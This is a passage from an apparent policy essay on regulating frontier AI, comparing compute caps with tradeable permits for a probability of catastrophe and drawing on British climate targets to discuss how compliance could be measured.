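Their scheme might even increase the danger. Greater efficiency lets a developer get a more capable model from the same chips, and in Gan's race model, risk rises with the number of labs at the frontier. Bornstein and Bedi's best example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that they think built cheaper models partly because American export rules limited its access to chips. If so, a cap on compute may push developers to find ways to use less of it.

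A cap tied to risk would need permits for a probability of catastrophe instead of an amount of compute. A government that accepted a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year could issue 1,000 permits a year, each for a one-in-a-million chance. Before a training run, a lab would have to hold enough permits to cover the risk that assessors estimated for that run.

### Measuring compliance

British climate policy also began with a limit on risk. In 2008 the government's advisers recommended keeping expected warming close to 2 °C by 2100 and the chance of 4 °C below 1 percent. They used climate models to find paths of global emissions that met both conditions, then calculated that the UK's share was a cut of 80 percent below 1990 levels by 2050. Parliament put that target into law. After that, officials only had to count tonnes of emissions, which they could do from fuel sales.

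An AI regulator has no model that can turn a limit on risk into an amount of compute or a test score with similar confidence. The method's main attraction is that it doesn't require putting a dollar value on extinction, but outside assessors would still have to estimate the probability of extinction each month, and experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

The disagreement would affect how long a company had to spend on safety research. If the last model in Gan's scenario were a tenth as dangerous and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum period would fall from 17.2 months to 7.4. A company would therefore have an incentive to hire the assessor with the lower estimate.

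Choosing a ceiling still involves a judgement about damage, as critics of target-consistent pricing would expect. A cap of 1 percent a month lets each company impose, every month, a risk that costs Americans $34 trillion, more than a year of US output. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is set at the level that uses up exactly one year of delay, so it depends on how long the leading country can wait for its rival and not on harm.
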